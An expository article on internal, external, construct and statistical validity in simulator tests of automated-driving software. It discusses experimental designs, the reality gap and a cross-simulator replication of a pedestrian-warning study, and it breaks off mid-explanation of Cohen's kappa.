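# Internal and external validity in simulator tests of automated vehicles

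## Simulator studies of automated vehicles and the kinds of validity

A simulator study of an automated vehicle runs driving software in a computer model of a road and records what the vehicle does. The software may be a complete automated driving system (ADS), which steers, accelerates and brakes, or a driver-assistance function such as a collision warning. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term ADS for both. Testers call the software they are studying the system under test.

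In simulator studies of automated vehicles, internal validity concerns what caused a result, and external validity concerns whether the same result would occur on other roads, in other weather or in a physical car. Both terms come from research methods in psychology and education, and software testers have adopted them with little change.

### Why engineers test driving software in simulation

To show with statistical confidence that an ADS matches the fatality rate of human drivers, a company would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of test driving on public roads, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. A large fleet can now drive that far. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports a total of more than 200 million miles, about 320 million kilometres. But a change to the software can require new evidence, and every test drive exposes other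 people to the failures it is meant to find. In a simulator, an engineer can stage the same near-collision a thousand times, on many computers at once, without injuring anyone.

Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, give some practical reasons for testing in simulation. Engineers can simulate a car before a prototype exists, and they can reuse a model once it is built. The number of possible tests also favours simulation. They cite a calculation that gave 10³¹ possible test cases for an example set of scenarios, which a reduction method cut to 120 million. They warn that such figures rest on many assumptions. No test track could run 120 million tests. At one minute per test, they would take one computer about 228 years, or a thousand computers about 12 weeks.

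In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that they comply through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual tools must meet credibility criteria.

### What a simulator computes

A driving simulator advances in time steps, each a small fraction of a second. Within a step it works through roughly this list, though the order differs between simulators:

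1. The road and the weather: lanes, surface, buildings, light, rain. Most of this stays constant during a test, but the other models depend on it.
2. Other road users: the simulator moves each car and pedestrian to a new position, either along a script or by a behaviour model that reacts to the traffic.
3. Sensor signals: from all those positions it computes what a camera, radar or lidar (a laser scanner) on the car would register.
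4. The system under test receives the signals and returns a steering, throttle or brake command, or a warning.
5. Vehicle motion: a model of the car's mechanics turns the command into a new position and speed, and the clock moves on.

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used the commercial simulator Pro-SiVIC, whose simulated sensors sent new data every 40 milliseconds. A car at 72 km/h travels 0.8 metres in that time.

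Every item on the list is a model that leaves things out. An engineer may describe the car's motion with a single-track model, which merges the left and right wheels of each axle into one, or with a slower but more accurate double-track model. The single-track model may be accurate enough for gentle lane keeping but not for a hard swerve. Steimle and colleagues prefer "sufficiently valid" to "valid" because a model can only be good enough for a stated purpose. Testers can also replace parts of the model with physical equipment, for instance by feeding simulated sensor data to the car's actual on-board computer.

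### Closed-loop tests and fixed recordings

Engineers can also test driving software on recordings of earlier drives. In the simplest version, the software proposes a path and a program measures how far it strays from the human driver's. This is called open-loop testing because the software's proposals don't affect the next frame of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the software's commands move the simulated car and so change what it senses next. If the car brakes late, it ends up closer to a pedestrian and has to respond from there. Waymo regards replay as insufficient for rare, fast-moving situations because the recorded traffic doesn't react when the car swerves or brakes.

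Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same software differently. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons. Recordings keep the software in situations that an expert driver got into, whereas in a closed loop it faces situations that its own driving creates. Open-loop scores often penalise an equally good path that differs from the recorded one. Recorded traffic gives no feedback. Closed-loop results also depend on things that recordings lack, such as the controller that turns a planned path into steering, and chance variation between runs.

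In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores. Among seven planners (programs that choose the car's path), distance from the human's path did not reliably predict closed-loop driving scores. UniAD's paths were the closest to the human's, but its driving score was the second worst. A richer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, was a much better predictor. NAVSIM replays recorded traffic and checks whether a planned path avoids collisions, stays in the drivable area and makes progress. Its ranking of eight planners had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop ranking, where 1 means identical order. One planner, SafeDrive, still fell from third place to fifth. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for overcautious, slow driving, but that explanation is shaky because they also say the scoring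 protocol behind these figures moves slow-driving infractions into a separate metric. The correlation is also based on only eight planners.

Tests on recordings are still quick and almost perfectly repeatable, and they suit narrow questions, such as whether a detector finds the pedestrian in an image. Claims about how a car drives require closed-loop tests.

### Scenes, scenarios and one simple study

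Testers describe what happens in a simulation in terms of scenes and scenarios. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) adopts definitions of both from earlier work, with small changes. A scene is a snapshot of the scenery, the movable objects and the relations among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, beginning with an initial scene. Whether an object counts as scenery or as a movable object depends on the script. An aluminium can that lies still throughout is scenery. If it has to roll into the lane, the tester must declare it a movable object beforehand, because a simulator cannot move scenery.

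Scenarios come at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses from the right in front of a car". A logical scenario has a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario has one value for each. A concrete scenario with a criterion for judging the outcome is a test case.

Borg and colleagues tested a scenario of just this sort. Their system under test, PeVi, warns a driver about pedestrians inside a rectangular area ahead of the car. The scene was about as plain as a street can be: one car, one pedestrian and a straight road without buildings. Five quantities varied from test to test:

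| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Car speed | 1 to 25 m/s |
| Pedestrian's starting distance ahead of the car | 20 to 85 m |
| Pedestrian's starting distance to the side | 2 to 15 m |
| Pedestrian's direction | 40° to 160° |
| Pedestrian's speed | 1 to 5 m/s |

The road, the surroundings and the car's starting point stayed fixed. At every time step the simulator reported the distance from the car to the pedestrian, the distance from the warning area to the pedestrian, and the time to collision (the seconds until impact if both keep their current velocities). The researchers took the minimum of each. They counted a scenario as critical if it ended in a collision or a near miss (at most 1 metre or 0.5 seconds), and as a safety violation if PeVi had also failed to detect the pedestrian.

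Borg and colleagues let a search algorithm change all five quantities at once because they wanted to find dangerous combinations. A smaller study would be better for testing whether speed makes PeVi miss pedestrians. The varied factor would be the car's speed, say 10 m/s against 20 m/s. Everything else would be a fixed factor, and the outcome would be whether PeVi detects the pedestrian.

Testing the effect of speed alone takes some care. Suppose the pedestrian starts 50 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side, and walks straight across at 2 m/s. At 20 m/s the car and the pedestrian reach the same point after 2.5 seconds. At 10 m/s the car needs 5 seconds, by which time the pedestrian is 5 metres past its line and no longer in danger. To keep the encounter dangerous at the lower speed, the engineer has to start the pedestrian 25 metres ahead, which changes the starting distance as well as the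 speed. She must decide whether to hold the starting distance or the time to reach the pedestrian constant, and "the effect of speed" means something different in each case.

PeVi only warns and never brakes, so its output never changes what it senses next. A test of PeVi therefore lacks the feedback of a closed-loop test, even though the simulator computes every signal anew.

### Four kinds of validity

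The psychologist Donald Campbell defined internal and external validity in 1957. In 1963, Campbell and Stanley used these concepts to compare designs for educational research in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. For them, internal validity was about whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, and external validity was about which populations, settings and measurements the effect extends to. They considered an experiment uninterpretable without internal validity, and noted that features that strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other.

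Cook and Campbell expanded the distinction between internal and external validity to four kinds in 1979, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, refined the definitions that most researchers now cite. They define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. So, strictly speaking, a simulator or test design has no validity of its own, and the same hundred runs may support one conclusion well and another badly. The small PeVi study can illustrate all four kinds.

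Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the supposed cause and the outcome vary together, and how strongly. Suppose the engineer runs ten tests at each speed, drawing the pedestrian's starting point at random within a narrow band, and PeVi misses four pedestrians at the low speed and six at the high one. If speed made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. With a hundred tests at each speed and 40 and 60 misses, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred.

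Internal validity concerns whether the link between speed and misses is causal. If the engineer ran the slow tests on Monday, updated the simulator overnight and ran the fast tests on Tuesday, the update might have caused the extra misses. Campbell and Stanley called this threat "instrumentation", a change in the measuring device. Running both speeds in random order on one version of the simulator removes this threat.

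Construct validity concerns whether a study's measures represent the concepts in its conclusion. In one of the two simulators that Borg and colleagues used, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 171 of 400 critical scenarios, but the simulator still recorded a collision in all 171. Detection is a poor measure of safety when nothing makes the car brake. Shadish and colleagues also apply construct validity to settings, so it is fair to ask whether a strip of road with no buildings represents "an urban street".

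External validity is whether the causal relationship still holds when the people, settings, treatments or measurements change. The engineer may have shown beyond doubt that speed causes misses on her straight, dry road, but the effect may be larger, smaller or absent on a bend, in rain or with a newer camera.

Campbell and Stanley named twelve threats, eight to internal validity and four to external validity. They had classrooms in mind, and some of the threats, such as pupils growing tired or older, have no counterpart in software. Others carry over quite well, including statistical regression, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average on a second measurement. If an engineer picks the worst scenarios from a batch of noisy runs and reruns them without repairing anything, the scores will tend to improve.

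### Realistic settings and results that generalise

Researchers often confuse external validity with ecological validity. Shadish and colleagues explain that ecological validity originally referred to a method of choosing a study's settings and participants to reflect the conditions in which people will apply its results. The term now commonly means the realism of a setting. A study can have a realistic setting or results that generalise without having both.

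A physical car with PeVi might make thirty passes down an actual shopping street at noon in dry weather, with a dummy pedestrian stepping out each time and PeVi detecting it each time. Hardly anything about this test is artificial. But it samples only one street in one set of conditions, so it offers little guidance about how PeVi would perform in the evening on a street that runs west, with the sun low behind the pedestrian and glare in the camera.

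For some questions, even a bare simulation can give results that apply to real roads. If a simulated car brakes at a constant 7 m/s² on an empty plane, it stops in about 7 metres from 10 m/s and about 29 metres from 20 m/s, so doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. That ratio holds on any level road where the car brakes equally hard from both speeds, however crude the simulated scenery.

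A missing detail matters if it would change the effect under study, which statisticians call an interaction. Leaving out distant mountains probably doesn't matter in the PeVi study, but leaving out parked vans might matter a lot. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van gives a fast car less time than a slow one, so speed could have a larger effect on a real street than on an empty one.

### The reality gap

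The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding physical test. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways it misleads testers. If driving in the simulator is easier than in the real world, it creates false confidence, because the system passes in simulation but fails on the road. The simulator can also produce false alarms, which are failures that no physical test reproduces, and these lead engineers to look for defects that exist only in the simulator. The gap can arise in any part of the set-up, including the road, the other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's position, the car's mechanics and the on-board computer. Physical tests can measure it, at some expense.

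Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish the gap from fidelity and flakiness. Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the thing it represents. Flakiness is variation between repeated runs of the same simulated test. Flakiness makes the gap harder to measure, but a simulator that gives the same result every time can still be inaccurate.

The reality gap is one of several threats to external validity. Suppose a simulator copies one street so well that every simulated result matches a physical run there. The gap is zero for that street, but the engineer still has no evidence about snow, a car with a higher-mounted camera or next month's software release. She would have the same doubts if she had run all her tests on the physical street.

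A simulator can also differ from reality and still support a correct conclusion. Suppose the simulated brakes are 10 per cent too strong at every speed. From 20 m/s, the simulated car stops in 26 metres and the physical car in nearly 29. An engineer who requires a stop within 27 metres would wrongly conclude that the physical car meets the requirement, but one studying only how braking distance grows with speed would get the right answer, because both cars need four times the distance at twice the speed.

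## Choosing how simple the test scene should be

How much an engineer can leave out of a test scene depends on what she intends to claim, so she should settle the claim first. The same is true of the simulated vehicle. Brakes that are 10 per cent too strong mislead an engineer who has to check a stopping distance, but not one who studies how that distance grows with speed.

### Four claims and the scenes they need

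To show that a failure exists, an engineer needs one scene in which it happens. The scene can be simple and unlikely, as long as it lies within the system's operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and traffic its makers intend it for). A simple scene also makes the cause of the failure easier to find, because it contains fewer possible causes.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the simulator may leave out the conditions that cause them. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for finding failures in driving software, ran its searches in a two-dimensional traffic simulator with two vehicles. Such a search can find a bad lane change, but not a camera blinded by low sun. More varied roads let a search cover more situations, and *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used six road networks modelled on real road segments.

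Simplifying the simulator can hide failures too. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested the driving system Autoware Mini in a scenario where a slower car cuts in ahead. Their simple simulator gave the software the true positions of other objects and moved the car with a simple formula. The detailed one, CARLA, computed lidar signals and rigid-body physics. In six searches of 2.5 hours each, the simple simulator ran about 612 tests per search and found no failures that were confirmed in CARLA. Searches in CARLA ran only 320 tests each but found about 129 failures.

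Comparing two software versions requires a scene in which their results can differ. If both always detect the pedestrian on an empty street at noon, or both always fail on a very dark street, the test does not show which is better. Realism matters less for a claim about which version is better, because a simulator error that shifts both versions' results by the same amount does not change the difference between them.

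When a test is meant to show that a system meets a requirement, the wording of the requirement determines the scenes, and that wording may be vague. Car manufacturers required PeVi, the pedestrian warning system that Borg and colleagues tested, to detect pedestrians in or near the warning area when there was a risk of collision and the pedestrian was close to the car. They didn't specify how close, or how great a risk. Researchers and PeVi's engineers had to define both numerically before any scene could test the requirement.

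Claims about risk on real roads are the most demanding, because the scenes have to cover what the vehicle will meet and how often. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW estimated this risk for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For each hazardous scenario, the company uses fleet data and test-track experiments to estimate how often conditions occur and how they affect the sensors, then simulates combinations of those conditions. The narrow operational design domain makes this easier because BMW can leave out city junctions, where the system doesn't drive.

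### The effect in one fixed scene

The outcome of one simulated run can be written as a function of four things:

*Y* = *f*(*a*, *s*, *m*, *u*)

Here *a* is the factor the engineer varies, *s* is the scene, *m* is the simulator, and *u* is chance, meaning whatever differs between two runs with identical settings. Suppose *a* is the version of a pedestrian detector, and *Y* is 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The effect of the new detector in scene *s* and simulator *m* is then a difference between two averages over many runs:

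Δ(*s*, *m*) = average of *f*(new, *s*, *m*, *u*) − average of *f*(old, *s*, *m*, *u*)

Take a hypothetical case, with made-up miss rates for the same street in two kinds of weather:

| Scene | Old detector | New detector | Effect of the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, empty street | 10% | 4% | −6 points |
| Same street, heavy rain | 20% | 28% | +8 points |

Testing both detectors in the same fixed scene prevents weather and other scene conditions from acting as confounders, which are factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. If one team tested the old detector in clear weather and another tested the new one in rain, the miss rate might rise from 10% to 28%, an apparent deterioration of 18 points. With the weather swapped, it might fall from 20% to 4%, an apparent improvement of 16 points. Neither figure would be the effect of changing the detector in clear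 weather or in rain.

With a simple scene, the engineer can't see interactions. The detector's effect in rain differs from its effect in clear weather by 8 − (−6) = 14 points, but she can't find this difference by testing only on the clear street. More runs there will make her surer of the 6-point improvement without giving her any information about rain. Her conclusion is correct for the street she tested, but it becomes false if she reports without qualification that the new detector misses fewer pedestrians.

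### What added realism costs

Testing more scenes would help, but the number of runs grows quickly. Suppose the engineer lists six features of a real street: weather, time of day, curvature, parked vehicles, traffic and the pedestrian's clothing. With four levels of each, she has 4⁶ = 4,096 scenes. Repeating each scene 20 times takes 81,920 runs for each software version.

In the SimFusion experiments, a CARLA test of emergency braking for a pedestrian took about 30 seconds, including the overhead of the search. At that speed, 81,920 runs, which cover six factors at four levels with 20 repeats, would take one computer four weeks. A highway test in BeamNG.tech, another detailed simulator, took 320 seconds, which would extend the same programme to ten months. A company with a hundred computers could finish the CARLA runs in about seven hours, so testing six factors is feasible. But ten factors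 at four levels make more than a million scenes, and running each one 20 times at the CARLA speed would take one computer 20 years.

Twenty repeats are also too few to reliably detect a drop in the miss rate from 10% to 4%. On average, 20 runs contain two misses at the 10% rate and fewer than one at the 4% rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in one scene, at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer would need about 280 runs of each detector.

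*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) studied how perception errors affect safety in some 19,000 simulated runs, with about 50 in each of 200 conditions with an injected error and about 9,000 without one. With 50 runs, a 20% collision rate can be estimated only to within about 11 percentage points either way. The researchers therefore pooled the conditions in regression models, which is how experimenters generally learn from scenes with few runs each.

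### Full factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors' levels. Statisticians developed such designs for agriculture, and Yates's *Complex Experiments* already recommended them for other fields, such as cotton spinning.

Full factorial designs can reveal effects that changing one factor at a time misses. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data on how far away a sensor detects an obstacle jutting into the lane. Four factors each have a low and a high level: the obstacle's sideways offset, its angle to the road (0° or 30°), the car's speed (8 or 17 m/s) and rain. The one-at-a-time plan starts with every factor low and raises each one alone, which takes five combinations, or 100 runs with 20 repeats of each. Analysis of these runs identifies offset and speed as important, but not the angle. The full factorial design has 2⁴ = 16 combinations,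 or 96 runs with six repeats of each. It shows that the angle also matters and that its effect depends on speed.

Because Werling and colleagues generated the data from a known formula, the reason for the miss is plain. With −1 for a low level and +1 for a high one, detection distance is

*y* = 3 + *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₂*x*₃ + noise,

where *x*₁ is the offset, *x*₂ the angle and *x*₃ the speed. Rain has no effect. The one-at-a-time plan tests the angle only at low speed. There *x*₃ = −1, so the two terms containing the angle become −2*x*₂ + 2*x*₂ and cancel. At high speed they add up to −4*x*₂, and turning the obstacle from 0° to 30° cuts the detection distance by 8 units. The baseline with everything low plays the part of a minimal scene, and in that scene the angle truly has no effect. Coefficients that cancel exactly are a textbook convenience, but partial cancellation would mislead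 people as well.

The factorial design's confidence intervals were also about a third narrower than the one-at-a-time plan's, even though it used four fewer runs. Each of its 96 runs has a high or a low value of every factor, so it compares 48 runs with 48 for each factor, while the one-at-a-time plan compares 20 with 20.

Full factorial designs need many runs, and with two levels per factor they can't show an effect that peaks in between. They also can't reveal an interaction that the simulator doesn't contain. *CARLA-Round* (2026), a simulated dataset of roundabout traffic, crosses five kinds of weather with five traffic densities. The simulation slows drivers by 12 per cent in soft rain and 20 per cent in hard rain, and adds this to a separate adjustment for each driver's temperament. If an analyst found that rain slows cautious and aggressive drivers equally, the result would simply reflect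 how the simulation was programmed.

### Running only a fraction of the combinations

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the combinations. It saves runs by mixing some effects together, a problem statisticians call aliasing. To see how this can go wrong, take the hypothetical detectors again and add light as a third factor, with the assumption that dusk makes no difference at all. A full factorial would need eight combinations. An engineer could halve that:

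| Detector | Weather | Light | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Clear | Dusk | 10% |
| Old | Heavy rain | Day | 20% |
| New | Clear | Day | 4% |
| New | Heavy rain | Dusk | 28% |

The two dusk rows average 19% and the two daytime rows 12%, so dusk seems to add 7 percentage points. That false effect is the interaction between detector and weather, which the plan cannot separate from light, even though it tests each detector in both weather conditions and both light conditions. StatsRef's *Fractional factorial designs* describes the same four-run layout as working well as long as the interaction is small.

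A design's resolution describes how severely it mixes effects. The four-run plan has resolution III, in which single-factor effects mix with two-factor interactions. SAS, the statistical software company, warns that such designs offer no protection against interactions. At resolution IV, single-factor effects are free of two-factor interactions, but those interactions mix with one another. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives a chemical example with four factors in eight runs, where the interaction of acid and catalyst cannot be distinguished from that of temperature and monomer. In a driving study of the same form, an engineer might be unable to tell whether the new detector is worse in rain or parked vans matter more at dusk. Resolution V separates all single-factor effects and two-factor interactions. SAS recommends it where resources allow, and resolution IV otherwise.

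Testing only a fraction of the possible combinations of conditions is attractive when the test subjects are people. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) reports a study of how drivers take back control from a car. The study combined eight strategies for alerting the driver with four lead times and four side tasks, and each of the 41 participants drove 32 of the 128 combinations. The paper describes its estimates of each factor's effect as unbiased, but this is true only if the interactions between factors are negligible. In an array of 32 combinations, each pairing of strategy and lead time occurs with only one side task, so an interaction between strategy and lead time can be mistaken for an effect of the task.

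Researchers usually justify fractional designs by the sparsity-of-effects principle, the assumption that a few factors and low-order interactions drive most systems. Werling and colleagues also rely on it. The assumption is reasonable for screening a long list of factors, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim if the dangerous cases are the rare combinations of factors.

### Random scenes and series of studies

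Some features of a scene, such as the pedestrian's clothing and the fronts of the buildings, may affect the outcome, but nobody wants to study them. If the engineer draws these nuisance features at random for each run, they favour neither detector except by chance. She can reduce the effect of chance by running both detectors in each scene she draws.

Randomising gives an average over the scenes, which can hide differences between them. If it rains in half the runs, the old detector misses 15% of pedestrians and the new one 16%. The detectors look about equally good from these totals, although they differ in both kinds of weather. An engineer can recover the interaction if she records the weather in every run. The average also depends on how often she makes it rain, so a claim about actual roads requires weather frequencies from those roads.

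For the six four-level factors, the designs compare as follows, with 20 repeats of each scene and one software version:

| Design | Scenes | Runs | What the engineer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed scene | 1 | 20 | Any evidence about other scenes |
| One factor at a time | 19 | 380 | All interactions |
| Fraction of resolution IV | 64 | 1,280 | Knowing which pair of factors interacts |
| Full factorial | 4,096 | 81,920 | Time, and room for more factors |
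| New random scene each run | One per run | Any number | Control over which combinations occur |

The engineer can also spread the work over several studies. She might first measure the detector's effect on the bare street, then add rain because water on the lens plausibly matters, then cross rain with two or three other factors, and finally use random scenes to check for effects she didn't expect. Road shape belongs among the early additions. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that road geometry directly affects a vehicle's speed and steering, and criticises earlier work for analysing roads and driving behaviour separately.

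A series of tests takes time, and the software may change before it ends. An engineer who drops every factor that shows no effect in the simple scene may also drop one that matters in combination with another, as she would have dropped the obstacle's angle in the BMW example. She should keep a factor if there is a physical reason to expect such an interaction.

### Whether a disagreement in a simple scene carries over

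Borg and colleagues found that two simulators often gave different results for the same tests on a bare street. They write that they have "no reason to believe" these differences "would disappear for more complex scenes". How far do results from a bare street support that conclusion?

The claim that a set of simulators agree covers every scene, so a single counterexample refutes it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports a test of one lane-keeping system in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three curves. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. If repeated runs give the same verdicts, the three simulators are not interchangeable. A simple scene makes the counterexample more informative, because it has no buildings or traffic that could have caused the disagreement.

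One example can't establish that a disagreement between simulators persists in complex scenes, because that is a claim about many scenes. Suppose that on an empty street a detector spots a pedestrian at 45 metres in one simulator and at 30 metres in the other. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away, the detector spots her at 15 metres in both simulators, and the disagreement disappears. Heavy rain might instead increase the disagreement if the simulators model water on the lens differently. So the size of the gap on the empty street can't be used to predict its size in other scenes.

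The SimFusion data are consistent with this. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The pass or fail verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner tested on a highway with two to four other vehicles. The software, the simulators and the failure criteria changed along with the scene, so this difference doesn't show that busier scenes produce more disagreement. The FrenetiX tests alone give better evidence that agreement depends on the scenario. When a classifier trained on the scenario settings predicted agreement, it was right about 74% of the time, compared with an overall agreement rate of 62%.

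Borg and colleagues saw "no reason to believe" that the disagreement between simulators would disappear in more complex scenes, and that is still a sensible default. If the simulators disagree on the bare street because of how they move a pedestrian, adding houses won't fix the problem, and it will probably appear in most scenes where the car can see a pedestrian. But if the cause is unknown, this argument doesn't hold, and the complex scenes are worth running to check whether the disagreement persists.

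### The dispute over which validity comes first

Researchers who agree on all of this may still disagree about where to begin. Siegmund, Siegmund and Apel (2015), in *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 79 members of software engineering programme committees and editorial boards. Of these, 51% leaned towards external validity, 20% leaned towards internal validity, and 29% wanted a balance.

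Most respondents who favoured external validity did so because they wanted research that industry could use. They distrusted artificial set-ups, and one wrote that a study maximising internal validity would have no value to the field. Those who favoured internal validity answered that nobody can trust a result without it, and that researchers have to control confounders before they can generalise.

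Respondents also disagreed about experiments without human participants, which include most simulator tests. Some argued that software, unlike people, can be inspected completely, so researchers should explain its behaviour exactly. Others argued that control is easy without people, and that the open question is how widely a result applies.

Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues repeated the survey with 68 respondents in *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026). More respondents still chose external validity, though by a slightly smaller margin, and no difference from the earlier answers was statistically significant. With samples of 79 and 68, a shift of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected, so opinion may have moved somewhat. Awareness of the trade-off between internal and external validity had grown, and nobody in the new survey denied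 that it existed. Several respondents recommended starting with a tightly controlled study and widening the scope step by step in later ones. One who favoured internal validity warned that a broad first study of a new question may overlook important confounders.

Part of the dispute is about terminology, since many respondents in both surveys treated external validity as a synonym for realism. The original questionnaire, the University of Passau's *The Future of Empirical Research in Software Engineering*, encouraged this by describing the externally valid option as "a practical, everyday setting". Mailach and colleagues changed that wording, but the confusion remained.

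Siegmund and colleagues also told respondents that a study can maximise only one of the two validities at a time. This is nearly true of studies on public roads, where a tester who wants varied weather must also accept whatever other conditions come with it. But the researchers acknowledge that an internally valid study can also be realistic and can generalise, for example if it uses a programming language that shares its main properties with many others.

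In a simulator the trade-off is weaker still. An engineer can add rain to her study without giving up any control, by testing both detectors in both clear weather and rain, but her estimates for clear weather become less precise. With 600 runs on the clear street, 300 for each detector, she can estimate the 6-point improvement to within about 4 points either way. If she moves half the runs to heavy rain, the margin on the clear street widens to nearly 6 points, and she can estimate the improvement in rain to within about 10 points. Her grounds for saying that the detector caused the difference are as good as before. In the terms of Shadish and colleagues, she loses some statistical conclusion validity, which she can recover by using more computers to run more tests.

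Computers don't help as much when the simulator itself is the factor under study. Each simulator has its own object library, so every object the engineer adds to the scene brings differences she didn't choose. Even on Borg and colleagues' bare street, the pedestrians' clothes and way of running differed between simulators. A street with shops, parked cars and cyclists would be more realistic, but it would have more mismatches, making it harder to tell which one caused a difference in the results.

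## Running the same tests in more than one simulator

Cross-simulator replication means running the same tests on the same system in a different simulator. It shows whether a result depends on the simulator that produced it, though it can't show how a physical car behaves. It takes some engineering and computer time. The bare street where PeVi had to detect one crossing pedestrian comes from an early study of this kind, in which Borg and colleagues ran the tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan from Siemens and Pro-SiVIC from ESI.

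### How the search found dangerous scenarios

In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues used a search algorithm to test PeVi in PreScan. Borg and colleagues, including Ben Abdessalem and Nejati, later moved the algorithm and PeVi to Pro-SiVIC, simplified the PreScan scene, and ran the tests in both simulators.

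PeVi needs two components to detect a pedestrian. A sensor component reports the position, speed and time to collision of nearby objects. If an object is inside the warning area or within 0.2 metres of it, and the time to collision is below a threshold, a camera component checks whether the object is a pedestrian. So PeVi can miss a pedestrian if the sensor doesn't register her, the computed time to collision stays too high, or the camera component doesn't recognise her.

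A test consists of five numbers that set the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. The search algorithm, NSGA-II, works on ten tests at a time. It mixes and alters their numbers, runs the new tests and keeps the most dangerous ones, which are those with the lowest values of three quantities: the pedestrian's distance from the car, her distance from the warning area, and the time to collision. A test can do well on one quantity and badly on another, so the algorithm favours tests that no other test beats overall. Each search ran for 150 minutes and produced ten scenarios. Forty searches (100 hours) per simulator gave 400 scenarios from PreScan and 400 from Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each simulator's 400 scenarios in the other one.

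### What the researchers matched and what still differed

The original PreScan scene had buildings along the road and a pedestrian who cast a shadow. Borg and colleagues removed the buildings and the shadow because they wanted to compare how the simulators model motion and sensing, not how they render a street. Pro-SiVIC users normally build scenes from ready-made pieces, so the researchers took a straight stretch of road from a standard scene and gave it a sky and lighting similar to PreScan's. They did not change PeVi. Even so, moving the tests to Pro-SiVIC took considerable engineering work during a two-month research visit.

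Some visible differences remained. PreScan's default pedestrian is a man who swings his arms as he runs, while Pro-SiVIC's is a woman in different clothes who pumps her arms like a sprinter. Mountains hide the horizon in Pro-SiVIC but not in PreScan, and the Pro-SiVIC road has a narrow dirt shoulder. The researchers matched the sensor settings as closely as they could, but each simulator has its own model of the camera's optics and of how strongly a pedestrian reflects radar.

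The simulators also communicate with PeVi differently. PreScan shares memory with it, so no data can be lost. Pro-SiVIC broadcasts a message every 40 milliseconds, and the program running PeVi was too slow to receive them all. It lost about one message in five, leaving gaps of 80 milliseconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 1.6 metres in that time, more than the 1 metre that counts as a near miss. The researchers therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent value of each quantity. If messages are lost at random, the chance of losing one particular message in at least half of 20 runs is about 0.3 per cent. Repetition would not help if the program always lost the same message, but the researchers also found that the lost messages were nearly identical to neighbouring messages.

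### Similar totals from different tests

All 800 scenarios ended in a collision or a near miss, as the search was designed to produce. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian, which the researchers counted as a safety violation, in 229 of the 400 PreScan scenarios and 236 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios. The search algorithm therefore finds dangerous scenarios in either simulator, but these totals alone are not enough to conclude that the choice of simulator hardly matters.

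But the two totals come from different tests, because each search chose its own scenarios. The reruns show what happened to the same tests in the other simulator:

| Outcome in the other simulator | PreScan's scenarios, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC's scenarios, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety violations originally** | **229** | **236** |
| Still a violation | 78 | 212 |
| Still dangerous, but PeVi detects the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
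| No longer a collision or near miss | 106 | 24 |
| **Pedestrian detected originally** | **171** | **164** |
| Becomes a violation | 38 | 0 |
| Still dangerous, and PeVi still detects the pedestrian | 114 | 64 |
| No longer a collision or near miss | 19 | 100 |

Only 34% of the violations found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Across all scenarios, the pass/fail result was the same in both simulators for 53% of those found in PreScan and 94% of those found in Pro-SiVIC.

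Some agreement would occur by chance even if the verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: it is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. With *p* as the observed agreement and *c* as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

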